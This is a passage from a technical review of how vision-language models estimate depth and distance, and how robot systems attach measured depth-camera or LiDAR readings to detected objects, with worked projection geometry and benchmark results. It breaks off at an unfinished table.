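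This comparison makes pictures look less useful than they are, because ChatGPT 5.5 may know more about microwaves than the open models do. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 20.8% without the photograph and 30.8% with it, mainly because the photograph helped it identify the object. The model scored 33.0% when everything except the object was greyed out, but 11.1% when only a different object from the same photograph was left visible.

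The shape of the scene mattered much less. Bending the whole picture the way a distorting lens does disturbs its perspective, but this reliably lowered the accuracy of only one of the 12 models. These questions are about size, not distance, but an error in an assumed size also makes the distance wrong.

### Cues that usually work

Questions about which object is nearer don't require a scale, so typical sizes matter less. Models often rely on shortcuts for these questions, such as assuming that the object higher in the picture is farther away. This works when a camera looks down at a level floor. *Why Far Looks Up* examined a benchmark in which the farther object was higher in 80.9% of the depth questions and lower in 10.7%. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 73.3% correctly when the farther object was higher and 41.7% when it was lower. With this mix of questions, the shortcut raises a model's overall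 score, which hides the errors it causes when the farther object is lower.

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested separately how apparent size and height in the picture affect the distance judgments of 11 VLMs. In computer-generated scenes of two objects, they made the nearer object look smaller or placed it higher in the picture, while keeping the other cue neutral. Qwen3-VL-8B was correct 94.4% of the time when both cues pointed to the right answer, 50.2% when size was misleading, and 42.8% when height was misleading. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% to 7.4% when height was misleading, so it nearly always chose the wrong object.

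Accuracy also fell in real photographs, where a depth sensor supplied the correct order, but the falls were smaller. Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 89.2% to 77.5% when size was misleading and to 75.0% when height was. In these photographs, the lower object was nearer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in height, while the larger object was nearer in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size. Height is therefore the more useful shortcut in ordinary scenes, but it also misled most of the models more than size did. A robot will meet exceptions regularly, such as when a lamp hangs close to its camera or a cup stands on a high shelf in front of a sofa.

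### When the wording matters more than the picture

Answers about depth can also depend on how the question is phrased. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, built scenes with five similar objects, one differing from the rest in size and depth. They placed the camera so that nothing in the picture revealed the odd object's depth, then added one or two of nine cues, such as shadows, haze, overlap or height in the picture. They asked models whether the odd object was nearer or farther than the others, using 1,026 different prompts across the dataset.

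The 12 VLMs scored between 47% and 56%, and none was reliably better than chance. The depth-estimation network Depth Anything V2 scored 52% on pictures without cues, which confirms that those pictures were ambiguous. With one cue, it scored 65%. It was nearly always right when that cue was height, while the VLMs averaged 54%.

The researchers compared how much each model's accuracy varied across groups of prompts and across groups of visual cues. The prompts caused more variation in all 12 models. The largest effect came from whether the question used "closer" and "farther", "front" and "rear", or "before" and "after". Many models were also biased toward one answer, most often "near", and stronger visual cues did not consistently reduce the bias.

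This is good evidence of language bias, but the comparison between words and pictures is less clear than it looks. If a model performs at chance with every cue, its accuracy can't vary much between cues, so the measured influence of pictures will be small however much the words matter. Some of the wording is unclear too, since "before" and "after" are odd ways to describe depth. The models were again small or old, and the only commercial ones were GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

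The VLMs in Zou and Marttinen's tests did far better when the cues agreed with the true order. Their models were mostly newer, their scenes had two distinct objects instead of five similar ones, and several cues were present at once. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

### The correct order inside the model

A model with low accuracy may lack depth information or fail to use it. To find out which, Zou and Marttinen examined the numbers the model uses to represent each part of the image. They averaged these numbers over each of two objects, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the difference which object was nearer. They trained it on scenes where size and height didn't indicate which object was nearer.

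In the scenes where height misled Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe was right 99.0% of the time and the model's own answers 42.8%. The correct order was therefore available inside the model even when its answer was wrong.

They then strengthened this signal. For each picture, they took the object that the probe identified as nearer and shifted the model's internal numbers for it further in the "nearer" direction. They shifted the numbers for the other object the opposite way. The shifts did not change the model's weights or use the correct answers for the test pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the shifts.

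| | Generated scenes, size misleads | Generated scenes, height misleads | Photographs, size misleads | Photographs, height misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.2 → 90.8 | 42.8 → 71.4 | 77.5 → 78.9 | 75.0 → 80.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.0 → 83.6 | 7.4 → 47.0 | 53.1 → 65.1 | 46.5 → 61.8 |
| InternVL3-38B | 39.0 → 44.8 | 24.2 → 32.2 | 70.8 → 70.8 | 63.2 → 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 43.2 → 51.8 | 34.0 → 37.6 | 60.3 → 52.6 | 39.6 → 38.2 |

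Shifting the numbers in random directions had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, so the gains come from the depth signal. Unused information is therefore a convincing explanation for the wrong distances Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision give in the generated scenes. The explanation is much weaker for photographs and for Gemma-4, whose answers about the photographs got worse.

Success with a probe and an intervention can also mislead. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach on questions about whether one object is above or below another. Their probe was right 94% of the time, and an intervention raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 59% to 79%. But the intervention had mostly strengthened the model's tendency to answer "above". When they replaced every picture with a plain grey one, it still added 19 points, compared with 21 with the real pictures.

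Zou and Marttinen checked their probe by replacing the photographs with grey images. Its accuracy on photographs in which height was a misleading cue fell from 82.6% to 40.3%, so the signal depends on the picture. The probe also sets the direction of each correction to an answer, so the corrections depend on the picture too.

All this evidence concerns the order of two objects, and a model can represent order without representing metres. In *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown*, Vo, Dao and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to read the depth of each image patch from Qwen3-VL. The probe worked well in the first layer of the language model, but its error was 12 times larger in the last. A more flexible probe could still recover the depth there, so the information was still present but harder to read. Zou and Marttinen, by contrast, could read the order of objects with a linear probe at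 every layer. This difference may help explain why models are better at comparing distances than at stating them.

### From the picture to the layout

Outside researchers can't examine the internal states of the strongest commercial models, but they can vary the models' inputs. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on true-or-false statements about generated scenes, such as that a cube would fit between two other objects. For each kind of statement, a simple reading of the flat picture gave the right answer exactly half the time.

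In one scene, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85 units, so the cube fits easily. But the cube is nearer to the camera and the gap is at a slant, so in the image the cube spans 132 pixels and the gap only 60. All three models said the cube would not fit. When Dan gave them a top-down scale map of the same scene, all three said it would.

Across all statements, the models were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the flat picture gave the right answer than when it was misleading. Part of this gap comes from statements about touching and "between", where the misleading cases were also harder for other reasons, such as a third object hiding the point of contact. Excluding these statements, the gap was 7 to 29 points. The models ran at low reasoning effort for these results. More reasoning narrowed the gap on questions about fit for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 but did not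 close it.

The models could reason about space, but they struggled mainly with turning the picture into a layout. When Dan supplied the objects' coordinates on the ground and a definition of each relation, they answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly. Exact pixel measurements together with depths also removed most of the gap on questions of fit.

Dan also had the models draw each scene from above. They mostly put the objects in the right order of depth, but they compressed depth relative to width. Dan scored the drawings on a scale where 0 is a layout copied from the flat picture and 1 is the true layout. On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 scored about 0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.60, which is close to what studies have found for people looking at real scenes. This kind of error would lead a robot to underestimate a gap that runs away from the camera compared with an equal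 gap that runs across the view.

### What this means for supplying a measurement

A sensor can supply geometric information that a model lacks. Dan's results with coordinates show how well this can work, but those coordinates were exact and already attached to the right objects, neither of which is guaranteed on a real robot.

A model that has depth information but doesn't use it may also fail to use a depth map. Zou and Marttinen gave Qwen3-VL-8B an estimated depth map along with the image. When size was a misleading cue, the model's accuracy was 48.6%, slightly lower than without the map. When height was misleading, accuracy rose only from 42.8% to 51.8%. Telling the model to avoid the two cues made it less accurate.

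Models can also favor the picture over measured depth. When Vo and colleagues added the photograph to a depth map, it did little harm if the objects' heights in the picture agreed with the sensor's depth order, but it cut accuracy by 33.5 points if they disagreed. The model had the relevant depth in both cases, but its answer followed the photograph more in the second.

The form of the depth information matters too. Vo and colleagues inserted true depth into the model's representation of the picture, and its accuracy at ordering depths rose from 75.5% to 88.6%. This shows that the language model can use depth when it is supplied in a suitable form. Vo and colleagues also argue that the result rules out a failure of perception, but a model that had never extracted depth from the picture would also benefit from receiving it.

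If a model bases its distances on typical values, a measurement has to replace those guesses. Giving the model information that only makes a calculation possible may not be enough. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, giving the models the camera's lens parameters as text did not improve their distances. A reading such as "chair: 3.0 m" leaves less for the model to work out, but the model can still ignore it.

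A designer can test for this by keeping the picture the same and changing the depth reading, the reverse of ViewDiag's approach. If the reading for the chair goes from 3.0 m to 4.0 m, the stated distance should also rise by a metre. If the answer is still "about two metres", the reading reaches the model but does not affect its answer.

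## How is a sensor reading attached to the object in an answer?

A VLM can name the objects in a picture, but measured distances come from a depth camera or LiDAR, which returns thousands of them without object labels. To say from a measurement that the chair is 3 m away, a robot's software has to find the chair in the picture, work out which readings came from it, reduce them to one number and pass that number on. Most systems do this with a chain of ordinary programs outside the VLM. Systems that let the model call measuring tools run much the same chain, but only when the model calls it.

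In *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure*, Saccon, Faraci and colleagues (2026) tested how much this chain reduces distance errors. They used a depth camera to record 151 arrangements of objects on a table. Six VLMs first estimated the distance to each object from the colour picture alone, and their median errors averaged 192 mm. When the VLMs only named the objects and other software read the distances from the depth camera, the average fell to 12 mm.

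Replacing the camera's readings with depth estimates from the network Depth Anything 3 gave an error of 71 mm. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from using a specialised program to estimate distance, and the rest came from measuring it. The gain from measurement matters a lot for a gripper, which would miss a cup if it closed 71 mm away.

Replacing estimated depth with measured depth cut the typical error by about five-sixths, but it cut the root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight, by only about a quarter, from 131 mm to 97 mm. The VLMs alone had a root mean squared error of 272 mm. The likely reason for the smaller improvement is association error, where a correct reading is attached to the wrong object or surface, which a better sensor can't fix.

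### Finding the object and its outline

A vision model first finds the object in the colour picture. Some models, like the YOLO detector that Gutierrez Maquilon and colleagues used in their aid for emergency responders, are fast but can only find objects from a fixed list of categories. Other models accept a phrase. Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) outlines every match for a short phrase such as "yellow cup", but its documentation rules out longer descriptions that refer to other things, such as "the cup next to the kettle".

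In the best version of the system by Saccon and colleagues, a vision-language model (VLM) first lists the visible objects as short phrases with their colour, size and shape. SAM 3 outlines them, and the VLM then gives each outlined object its final name. With GPT-5.4 as the VLM, this system estimated distances more accurately than GPT-5.4 did alone, and it correctly named almost as many objects (94% compared with 96%).

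An object's outline matters because a rectangular box around a chair also contains the wall behind it and the floor between its legs. A segmentation model such as SAM 3 produces a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. Masks are less reliable for distant objects, which cover few pixels. *Memory Over Maps* (2026), a method for locating objects in a building from stored pictures, discards any view whose mask has a median depth of more than 4 m, because masks from farther away tend to spill onto nearby surfaces.

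A simpler option is to have the VLM point to the object. *A Conversational Framework for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation with Distributed Generative AI models* (Ghasemzadeh Kakroudi and Pieters, 2026) describes a robot arm that picks up, places and hands over coloured dice. The VLM returns the pixel at the centre of the requested die, and the software reads the depth there. The software must also interpret positions in the units the VLM uses. If the VLM gives positions as fractions of the picture's width and height, reading them as pixels would put every object in the top left corner.

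Their results show how much depends on pointing to the right object. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the VLM and a small language model to interpret the commands, the arm completed all 45 trials. With a different pair of models and the same camera, arm and geometry, it completed 14 of 45. Some of those failures may have come from misread commands, since the language model had changed too.

Even the better VLM sometimes chose the wrong die, and in one such case its response expressed high confidence. The system therefore shows an operator the chosen pixel marked on the picture, along with its depth and position, and waits for approval before moving the arm. The marked picture is probably the most useful part, because the distance alone would not reveal the mistake if two dice were side by side and equally far away.

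### Looking up the distance

The software now has to find the readings that fall inside the mask. In a depth camera, the colour picture and the depth map usually come from separate sensors a few centimetres apart, so their pixels don't line up. RealSense, which makes depth cameras, describes the correction in its projection guide. The software turns each depth pixel into a point in space, converts that point to the colour camera's coordinates and calculates which colour pixel it lands on.

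When two depth readings land on the same colour pixel, the software keeps the nearer one. If the colour picture has more pixels than the depth map, some colour pixels receive no reading, so the software fills the holes by copying each reading into a small patch of pixels. An aligned depth map can therefore look more detailed than the measurements behind it.

Some pixels have no reading. RealSense cameras store a depth of zero for these, and the software has to remove the zeros before calculating anything. If 40% of a chair's pixels had no reading and the rest correctly read 3.0 m, including the zeros would give an average of 1.8 m.

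LiDAR produces a list of points in space instead of a depth map, so the software projects those points into the picture. The standard formula, given in OpenCV's *Camera Calibration* documentation for a camera without lens distortion, can be written as

s [u, v, 1]ᵀ = K (R P + t)

Here P is the point in the LiDAR's frame. The rotation R and the shift t are the extrinsics, which convert it to the camera's frame, and K contains the intrinsics. The result is the pixel (u, v), and s is the point's depth from the camera. If the converted point is X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead, and the focal length f is the same in both directions, the formula becomes

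u = c_x + fX / Z  and  v = c_y + fY / Z

where (c_x, c_y) is the pixel at the optical centre.

For example, a robot might have a camera with f = 552 pixels and c_x = 320, and a LiDAR 0.20 m behind it. The LiDAR measures a point on a chair 3.20 m ahead and 0.60 m to the right. The camera is 0.20 m closer to the chair, so Z = 3.00 m and X = 0.60 m, and the point lands at u = 320 + 552 × 0.60 / 3.00, or about 430. If the software ignored the distance between the sensors, the point would land about 7 pixels farther left. This error hardly matters for a wide chair, but it could put the readings from a thin pole outside the pole's mask.

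The software discards points behind the camera, because the formula assigns pixels to them too. It then keeps the points that land inside the mask.

### One number from many readings

Some of the remaining readings will still come from other surfaces, because masks are rarely exact and because beams pass through gaps in objects. Suppose ten LiDAR points land inside the chair's mask, at these distances in metres:

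2.95, 2.97, 2.98, 3.00, 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.04, 5.00, 5.02

The last two readings came from the wall. The average of all ten is 3.40 m, but nothing in the room is at that distance. The median is about 3.00 m, because two stray values at one end of the sorted list barely change the middle value.

Many systems remove outliers before taking the median. One common filter uses the quartiles, the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted list. Here they are 2.985 and 3.035 m, which are 0.05 m apart. *Edge-BehAV*, an outdoor navigation system described below, extends this range by half the gap on each side and keeps only the points inside it, which here means those between 2.96 and 3.06 m. The filter removes both wall points and the correct reading at 2.95 m, leaving seven points with a median of 3.00 m.

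The filter stops working when there are more stray points. If three of the ten came from the wall, the upper quartile would be about 4.5 m and the limits would be wide enough to include every point. The median would still be right, but only because most of the points are on the chair. If six of the ten came from the wall, the software would report the distance to the wall and label it "chair".

Saccon and colleagues compared the median over the mask with the simplest alternative, a single reading at the centre of the object's box. Over nine combinations of models, the median error averaged 13.2 mm with the mask and 15.8 mm with the single reading, and the mask did better in eight of the nine. The mask helped more with rare, large errors. With SAM 3 as the segmentation model, the root mean squared error was between 84 and 119 mm with the mask and between 188 and 242 mm with the single reading.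 A single reading can miss the object because the centre of the box can fall on the table behind it, or in the hole of a roll of tape.

As a compromise, the dice-handling arm takes the median of the valid readings in a five-by-five-pixel square around the point the VLM chose. This removes isolated faulty readings, but it helps little if the chosen point is on the wrong object.

A median gives the distance to the middle of the object's visible surface. For a cup, this is close enough to the distance under any other definition. For a long table that stretches away from the robot, the near edge could be a metre closer than the median, and the robot would hit that edge. A system that warns about collisions should instead report the nearest reliable reading on the object.

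### From a pixel to a position

The median gives the object's depth. To get its position, the software reverses the projection:

X = (u − c_x) Z / f  and  Y = (v − c_y) Z / f

*UNCLE-Grasp* (2026), a system for picking strawberries partly hidden by leaves, applies these formulas to every pixel with a valid depth. It then selects the 3D points that belong to the strawberry using an outline of the fruit in the colour image.

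In the example camera's picture, a chair and a table are both at the height of the image centre, so Y is zero for each. The chair is at u = 430 with a depth of 3.00 m, which puts it (430 − 320) × 3.00 / 552 = 0.60 m to the right. The table is at u = 180 with a depth of 4.00 m. Each object's range is √(X² + Z²), and its bearing is the angle whose tangent is X / Z.

| | Depth | Sideways position | Range | Bearing |
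|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 3.00 m | 0.60 m right | 3.06 m | 11.3° right |
| Table | 4.00 m | 1.01 m left | 4.13 m | 14.2° left |

For the chair, depth and range differ by 6 cm, which few listeners would notice. The difference grows towards the edge of the picture, and for an object 45 degrees to the side, the range is 41% greater than the depth.

Confusing either of them with the distance between objects causes a much larger error. The chair and the table are 1.61 m apart sideways and 1.00 m apart in depth, so the distance between them is √(1.61² + 1.00²) = 1.90 m. A VLM that received only the correct labels "chair 3.00 m" and "table 4.00 m" might subtract one from the other and answer that the objects are 1 m apart, which is too short by almost half.

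To work out how far apart two objects are, the model needs each object's direction or coordinates as well as its distance from the camera, whichever kind of distance the labels give. It is safer for the software to calculate the distance between the objects and supply that too, so that the model doesn't have to do the geometry.

### Into the robot's frame

The coordinates so far are measured from the camera, with X pointing right, Y down and Z forward. Robot coordinates usually have x forward, y left and z up, so the software has to swap the axes and change two signs. It then adds the camera's position on the robot. If the camera faces straight ahead and is 0.20 m in front of the robot's centre, the chair is at x = 3.20 m and y = −0.60 m. Its horizontal distance from the robot's centre is 3.26 m, and its bearing is 10.6 degrees, compared with 11.3 from the camera. If the camera also tilts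 or points to one side, the software has to rotate the coordinates before adding the camera's position.

These values are out of date as soon as the robot moves. To avoid measuring again at every step, the software can store the object's position in a frame fixed to the ground. If the robot is at (x_r, y_r) and faces the angle θ, an object at horizontal distance r and bearing ψ is at

(x_r + r cos(θ + ψ), y_r + r sin(θ + ψ))

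where ψ is positive to the left, so the chair's bearing is −10.6 degrees. The robot can now calculate its current distance to the chair from its own position, as long as the chair stays where it was and the robot's record of its own movement is accurate.

### Putting the value into the answer

Some systems pass the value to the VLM as a label drawn on the picture, as in the smoke-filled office, and others supply it as text. The software of Saccon and colleagues, for example, writes every object's name, position and depth to a structured file, which a planning program with a language model uses to choose the arm's movements. Text avoids the risk that the VLM misreads small digits in a crowded picture.

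The worked example suggests that an entry should state whether its number is a depth or a range, and where the measurement starts. "Chair: 3.00" does neither. "Chair 1: 3.06 m from the camera in a straight line, 11 degrees to the right" does both and is much harder to misuse. An entry should also include a number or other unique name for the object when there are two chairs, and the time of the measurement when the robot or the object is moving.

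Neither method ensures that the model repeats the number correctly. In a stricter design, the language model leaves a gap in the sentence for the distance, and ordinary software fills in the measured value. The model then can't alter the distance, but it can still name the wrong object.

Some systems never put the distance into words. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to decide which areas are unsafe, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign. A segmentation model outlines the sign, and the software widens the outline and uses depth readings to place the area on a grid map of the floor. It then counts the safe and unsafe points that fall in each square. A square with eight safe points and two unsafe ones gets a safety estimate of 0.8, and the robot may enter it only if the estimate is above a set threshold.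 This suits a robot that only has to avoid places, but someone who asks how far away the sign is still needs a number.

### A test outdoors

Salmasi, Yu and Westerlund (2026), in *Offline Vision-Language Navigation with Geometric Goal Localization for Outdoor Environments*, tested nearly the whole chain on a wheeled robot. Their system, Edge-BehAV, runs all its models on the robot's onboard computer and follows instructions such as driving to an orange cone while staying away from people. A language model extracts the goal's name from the instruction, the detector Florence-2 draws a box around that object, and a small segmentation model outlines it. The software then projects the LiDAR points into the image, applies the quartile filter and takes the median position of the remaining points.

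The system accepts a position only if at least seven points remain after filtering. With fewer, it calculates a bearing from the centre of the detector's box and drives in that direction until it is close enough to measure the position. A bearing requires only the image and the camera calibration, so the robot can approach the object without stating a distance it hasn't measured.

Once there are enough points, the robot stops and repeats the measurement with a new picture and scan. While the robot is moving, the picture, the scan and the robot's position estimate come from slightly different moments, so points can land on the wrong pixels. After the stationary measurement, the software stores the goal's position and switches off the detector. If it has stored the wrong object's position, no later step corrects the mistake.

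Salmasi and colleagues compared this measurement with a visual guess, the method of an older system called BehAV. They placed four objects at four distances checked with a tape measure. The table gives the error in metres, with Edge-BehAV first and the visual guess second.

| True distance | Cone | Car | Bicycle | Dumpster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.13 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.95 |
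| 5 m | 0.11 / 1.00 | 0.31 / 2.00 | 0.45 / 2.00 | 0.00 / 0.93 |
| 10 m | none / 0.00 | 0.13 / 1.00 | 0.39 / 5.00 | 0.01 / 1.90 |
| 20 m | none / 2.00 | 0.45 / 1.00 | 0.20 / 8.00 | 0.10 / 5.00 |

Edge-BehAV had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.20 m, compared with 2.05 m for the visual guess. Edge-BehAV's figure covers only 14 of the 16 placements because the cone returned too few LiDAR points at 10 and 20 m. Leaving out those two placements does not explain the gap, since the visual guess had an MAE of 2.20 m on the other 14. They do show a practical limit of LiDAR, whose beams spread out at fixed angles. An object twice as far away receives about a quarter as many points, so small objects are the first to fall below the minimum number needed.

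Edge-BehAV's error depended more on the kind of object than on its distance, averaging 0.03 m for the dumpster and 0.35 m for the bicycle. A dumpster has a large, solid surface, while many beams pass through a bicycle and hit whatever is behind it. A bicycle's visible surface can also extend well over a metre in depth, so the tape measurement and the median may be distances to different parts of it. One result for each placement isn't enough to separate these causes.

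The errors in the guesses for the cone, the car and the bicycle were all whole numbers of metres. The true distances were too, so the guesses must have been round numbers. The guess for the cone at 10 m was exactly right, but one correct answer is weak evidence that a system can measure distance.

### Why the driving results are harder to interpret

Edge-BehAV succeeded in 31 of 32 driving trials, with eight trials run in each of four scenarios. To succeed, the robot had to reach the goal within a tolerance of 1.0 ± 0.3 m, avoid collisions and obey the rule in its instruction. The only failure was in the scenario where it had to approach a cone while avoiding a puddle.

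When the robot fixed its goal, the distance was off by an average of 0.04 m in one scenario and 0.01 m in the other three. This is much better than the 0.20 m in the placement test, and Salmasi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the robot stopping before it measured. Stopping probably helped with the cone, which had errors of 0.11 and 0.13 m in the placement test. But the goal in two of the scenarios was a dumpster, which the system already measured almost perfectly, and no scenario used a bicycle.

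The older system, BehAV, succeeded in two of eight trials in one dumpster scenario and three of eight in the other, while Edge-BehAV succeeded in all 16. This comparison is not controlled, because the systems differed in more than how they obtained the distance. The released version of BehAV needed a person to type in the goal, based on a single distance estimate from a GPT model. It also lacked the part of Edge-BehAV's planner that uses LiDAR to steer away from obstacles.

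*BehAV* (Weerakoon, Elnoor and colleagues, 2024) originally used a different design, in which GPT-4o marked the goal's pixel in the image and converted it to a direction, and the system repeated this query as the robot drove. The robot succeeded in 70% to 90% of trials in the paper's own five scenarios. The low success rates in the later comparison therefore apply only to one way of running BehAV on two difficult tasks.

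Error in estimating distance is still the most convincing explanation for most of the gap. BehAV's estimate was off by an average of 3.38 m in one scenario and 1.50 m in the other. A robot that drives accurately to a goal 3 m from the real one fails. Both systems also avoided the forbidden areas about equally well. A controlled test would run the same planner twice on the same routes, changing only the source of the distance.

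### What measured labels did for people

A correct label is useful only if it improves what a person or robot does next. The smoke-filled office study by Gutierrez Maquilon and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology is one of the few studies to test this with people. It compared two assistants, one with measured depth and one without, both using Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The table gives each group's mean estimates in metres, first from video alone and then with an assistant's help.

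| | True distance | VLM without depth (9 people) | VLM with measured depth (7 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manikin | 3.22 | 2.81 → 2.56 | 2.64 → 2.97 |
| Window handle | 4.45 | 3.88 → 3.75 | 4.56 → 4.37 |

With measured depth, the standard deviation for the window handle fell from 2.29 to 0.24 m, as sharply as it did for the manikin. The paper reports that its error fell from 0.11 to 0.08 m, but this is the error of the group's mean. Judging by the means and standard deviations, a typical individual error fell from about 2 m to about 0.25 m, so measured depth helped people far more than the reported errors suggest.

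The small spread also suggests that the participants mostly repeated what they had heard, since people who trust a measured label will agree with one another even when it is wrong. In the paper's example, the assistant replies that the person is about 2.93 m away, while the manikin was at 3.22 m. If the participants heard similar figures, most of their remaining error came from the reading or from how the software attached it to the manikin, and the two decimal places implied far more precision than the figure had.

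Everyone first made the estimates from video alone, so some of the later improvement could come from practice. The other group is a partial check on this because it also made a second attempt, and its mean estimates got worse. But the groups were small, and their mean first estimates for the window handle already differed by 0.68 m.

The paper's claim about workload is weaker, because its results do not show that measured depth reduced effort. Mean workload was almost the same with either assistant, at 3.30 without depth and 3.29 with it on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.56 for video alone. The paper concludes that only the assistant without depth made the task more demanding, because the increase was statistically significant in that group (p = 0.039) but not in the group with depth (p = 0.686). However, the group with depth had fewer people and more varied ratings, which makes an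 increase harder to detect.

The evidence on situational awareness is somewhat better. The mean rating was 3.70 with video alone, 4.19 with the ordinary VLM and 4.74 with measured depth. The test statistic implies that all seven people in the depth group gave a higher rating than before. The order of the conditions is a problem here too, since people may feel more aware of a room the second time they see it.

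Replies took about 30 seconds, and several participants complained about the wait. This delay is tolerable when the robot and the victim are both still. But a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 15 m in that time, so the distance in the reply would apply to its earlier position, not its current one.

The smoke was virtual, so the depth camera worked in the clear air of an ordinary office. Real smoke can scatter or block the light that depth cameras depend on. The study therefore tested how people use measured distances when they can't see well, but not whether the robot could measure those distances in real smoke.

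## What changes when the model calls measuring tools or queries a 3D map?

In most of the systems above, a fixed program chooses what to measure and passes the result to the VLM. A model that can call measuring tools chooses the measurements for each question itself. A few tools can then serve many kinds of question, such as how far apart two objects are when no single picture shows both. But the model can also request the wrong measurement, or answer without requesting any.

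### How the work is divided

A tool here is an ordinary program that the model can call by writing a short structured request with the tool's name and inputs. The surrounding software runs the program, adds the result to the conversation and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another request.

In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, Grange and Glantz set up this loop for Qwen3.5-4B, a small VLM. The model picks the objects and operations, while ordinary code stores the coordinates and does the arithmetic. The tools accept only object names, such as "sofa", so the model can't miscopy a coordinate between steps.

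This restriction prevents an error that larger models make. In *SpaceTools*, Chen, Uy and colleagues (2025) gave several models tools for controlling a robot arm. GPT-5 sometimes invented camera parameters or grasp positions instead of reusing the values the tools had already calculated.

Putting camera parameters into the prompt is a poor substitute for a measuring tool. When Grange and Glantz gave Qwen3.5-4B the camera's intrinsics as text, its MRA on distances fell from 0.46 to 0.17 (on a scale where 1 is perfect). Removing the pictures lowered the score less, to 0.29.

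### One distance question from start to finish

One question is about the distance between the closest points of a TV and a picture on the wall. The correct answer is 3.20 m. In this run, the detection tool returned the true boxes around the objects instead of a network's estimates, so any error comes from the later steps.

The model first requests the TV's box. The software returns a centre at (−1.17, 0.36, 1.74), in metres, measured from the camera position that gave the best view of the TV. The model then requests the wall picture's box, whose centre is at (0.87, −0.22, 1.43), measured from a different camera position. Calculating the distance directly from these coordinates would give 2.14 m, which is meaningless because the two sets have different origins and axes.

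The model therefore has a second tool convert each box to a shared world frame, right after detecting it. The tool calculates

c_world = R c_camera + t

where R and t are the recorded orientation and position of the camera for that picture. The TV's centre moves to (−2.96, 1.32, 0.78) and the wall picture's to (0.36, 0.94, 0.79). The centres are √(3.32² + 0.38² + 0.01²) = 3.34 m apart.

The question asks about the closest points, though, so the distance tool also subtracts how far each box extends towards the other:

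distance = max(0, ‖c_b − c_a‖ − p_a − p_b)

For each box, p = ½ (e₁|u₁·d| + e₂|u₂·d| + e₃|u₃·d|), where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the lengths of its sides, u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the directions of those sides, and d is the direction from one box's centre to the other's. Here the two boxes take up 0.29 m of the line between their centres. The tool returns 3.05 m, and the model writes "3.05" as its answer.

The answer is 15 cm too short even though the boxes are correct. The formula measures the gap only in the direction of the line between the centres, and for two boxes that gap is never larger than the shortest distance between them. With accurate boxes, any error therefore makes the gap seem too small, which is the safer error for a robot that has to fit through.

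Choosing the wrong definition of distance causes a far larger error. Suppose a wardrobe 0.6 m deep stands 0.5 m from the foot of a bed 2.0 m long. Their centres are 1.8 m apart. Over all 401 distance questions, with true boxes, the surface formula had an MAE of 0.077 m against the benchmark's answers, while the distance between centres had an MAE of 0.644 m. No sensor can correct this error, because both calculations already use the true boxes.

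### Most detectors made the answers worse

A robot doesn't have true boxes, so Grange and Glantz also ran the tools with four kinds of estimated geometry. Three came from OVMono3D, Cube R-CNN and WildDet3D, which are networks that estimate a 3D box from one image. The fourth came from a pipeline that draws a 2D box around the object with a detector, then takes the depth inside it from Depth Pro, a depth-estimation network. The questions come from the part of ReVSI-Bench that uses ARKitScenes, a collection of indoor scans.

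| Source of the geometry | Distance (MRA) | Distance (MAE) | Object size (MRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.46 | 0.94 m | 0.58 |
| OVMono3D | 0.26 | 1.56 m | not tested |
| Cube R-CNN | 0.32 | 1.25 m | 0.34 |
| Flat box and Depth Pro | 0.32 | 29.8 m | 0.34 |
| WildDet3D | 0.74 | 0.48 m | 0.61 |
| True boxes | 0.94 | 0.13 m | 0.97 |

On distance questions, the model scored lower with three of the four pipelines than it did with no tools. A tool that returns a wrong number is worse than no tool if the model relies on that number. OVMono3D scored lowest even though it found every object in the questions, so a detector can find every object and still measure poorly.

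Depth Pro's mean absolute error of 29.8 m comes from a few huge errors, the worst of which was 10,187 m. Its median error was 0.99 m. A rule that rejects any distance longer than a building would have caught the worst cases, but the tools had none.

WildDet3D raised the score on distance to 0.74. It also raised accuracy in identifying which object is nearest to or farthest from another from 39.1% to 67.4%, and accuracy on direction from 25.9% to 73.4%. It barely helped with size, because its estimate of an object's longest side was typically off by 14%. This error matters less for the distance between two objects, which depends mostly on where their centres are.

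These gains are probably larger than they would be on a robot. Each question came with 16 pictures, and the software used the objects' true bounding boxes to pick the picture that showed each object best. The model with tools received only those one or two pictures, while the model without tools received all 16. Part of the improvement may come from the better pictures, and a fair comparison would give the model without tools the same selection. When Grange and Glantz let the model pick its own pictures, its choices were unreliable.

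### Separating perception errors from tool-use errors

A wrong answer can come from an inaccurate box or from the model misusing the tools. To distinguish these causes, Grange and Glantz used an oracle, a test condition that replaces one component's output with the correct answer. They also ran the same tools from a script that always makes the right calls in the right order. The table combines these conditions.

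| | True boxes, script | True boxes, model | WildDet3D, script | WildDet3D, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
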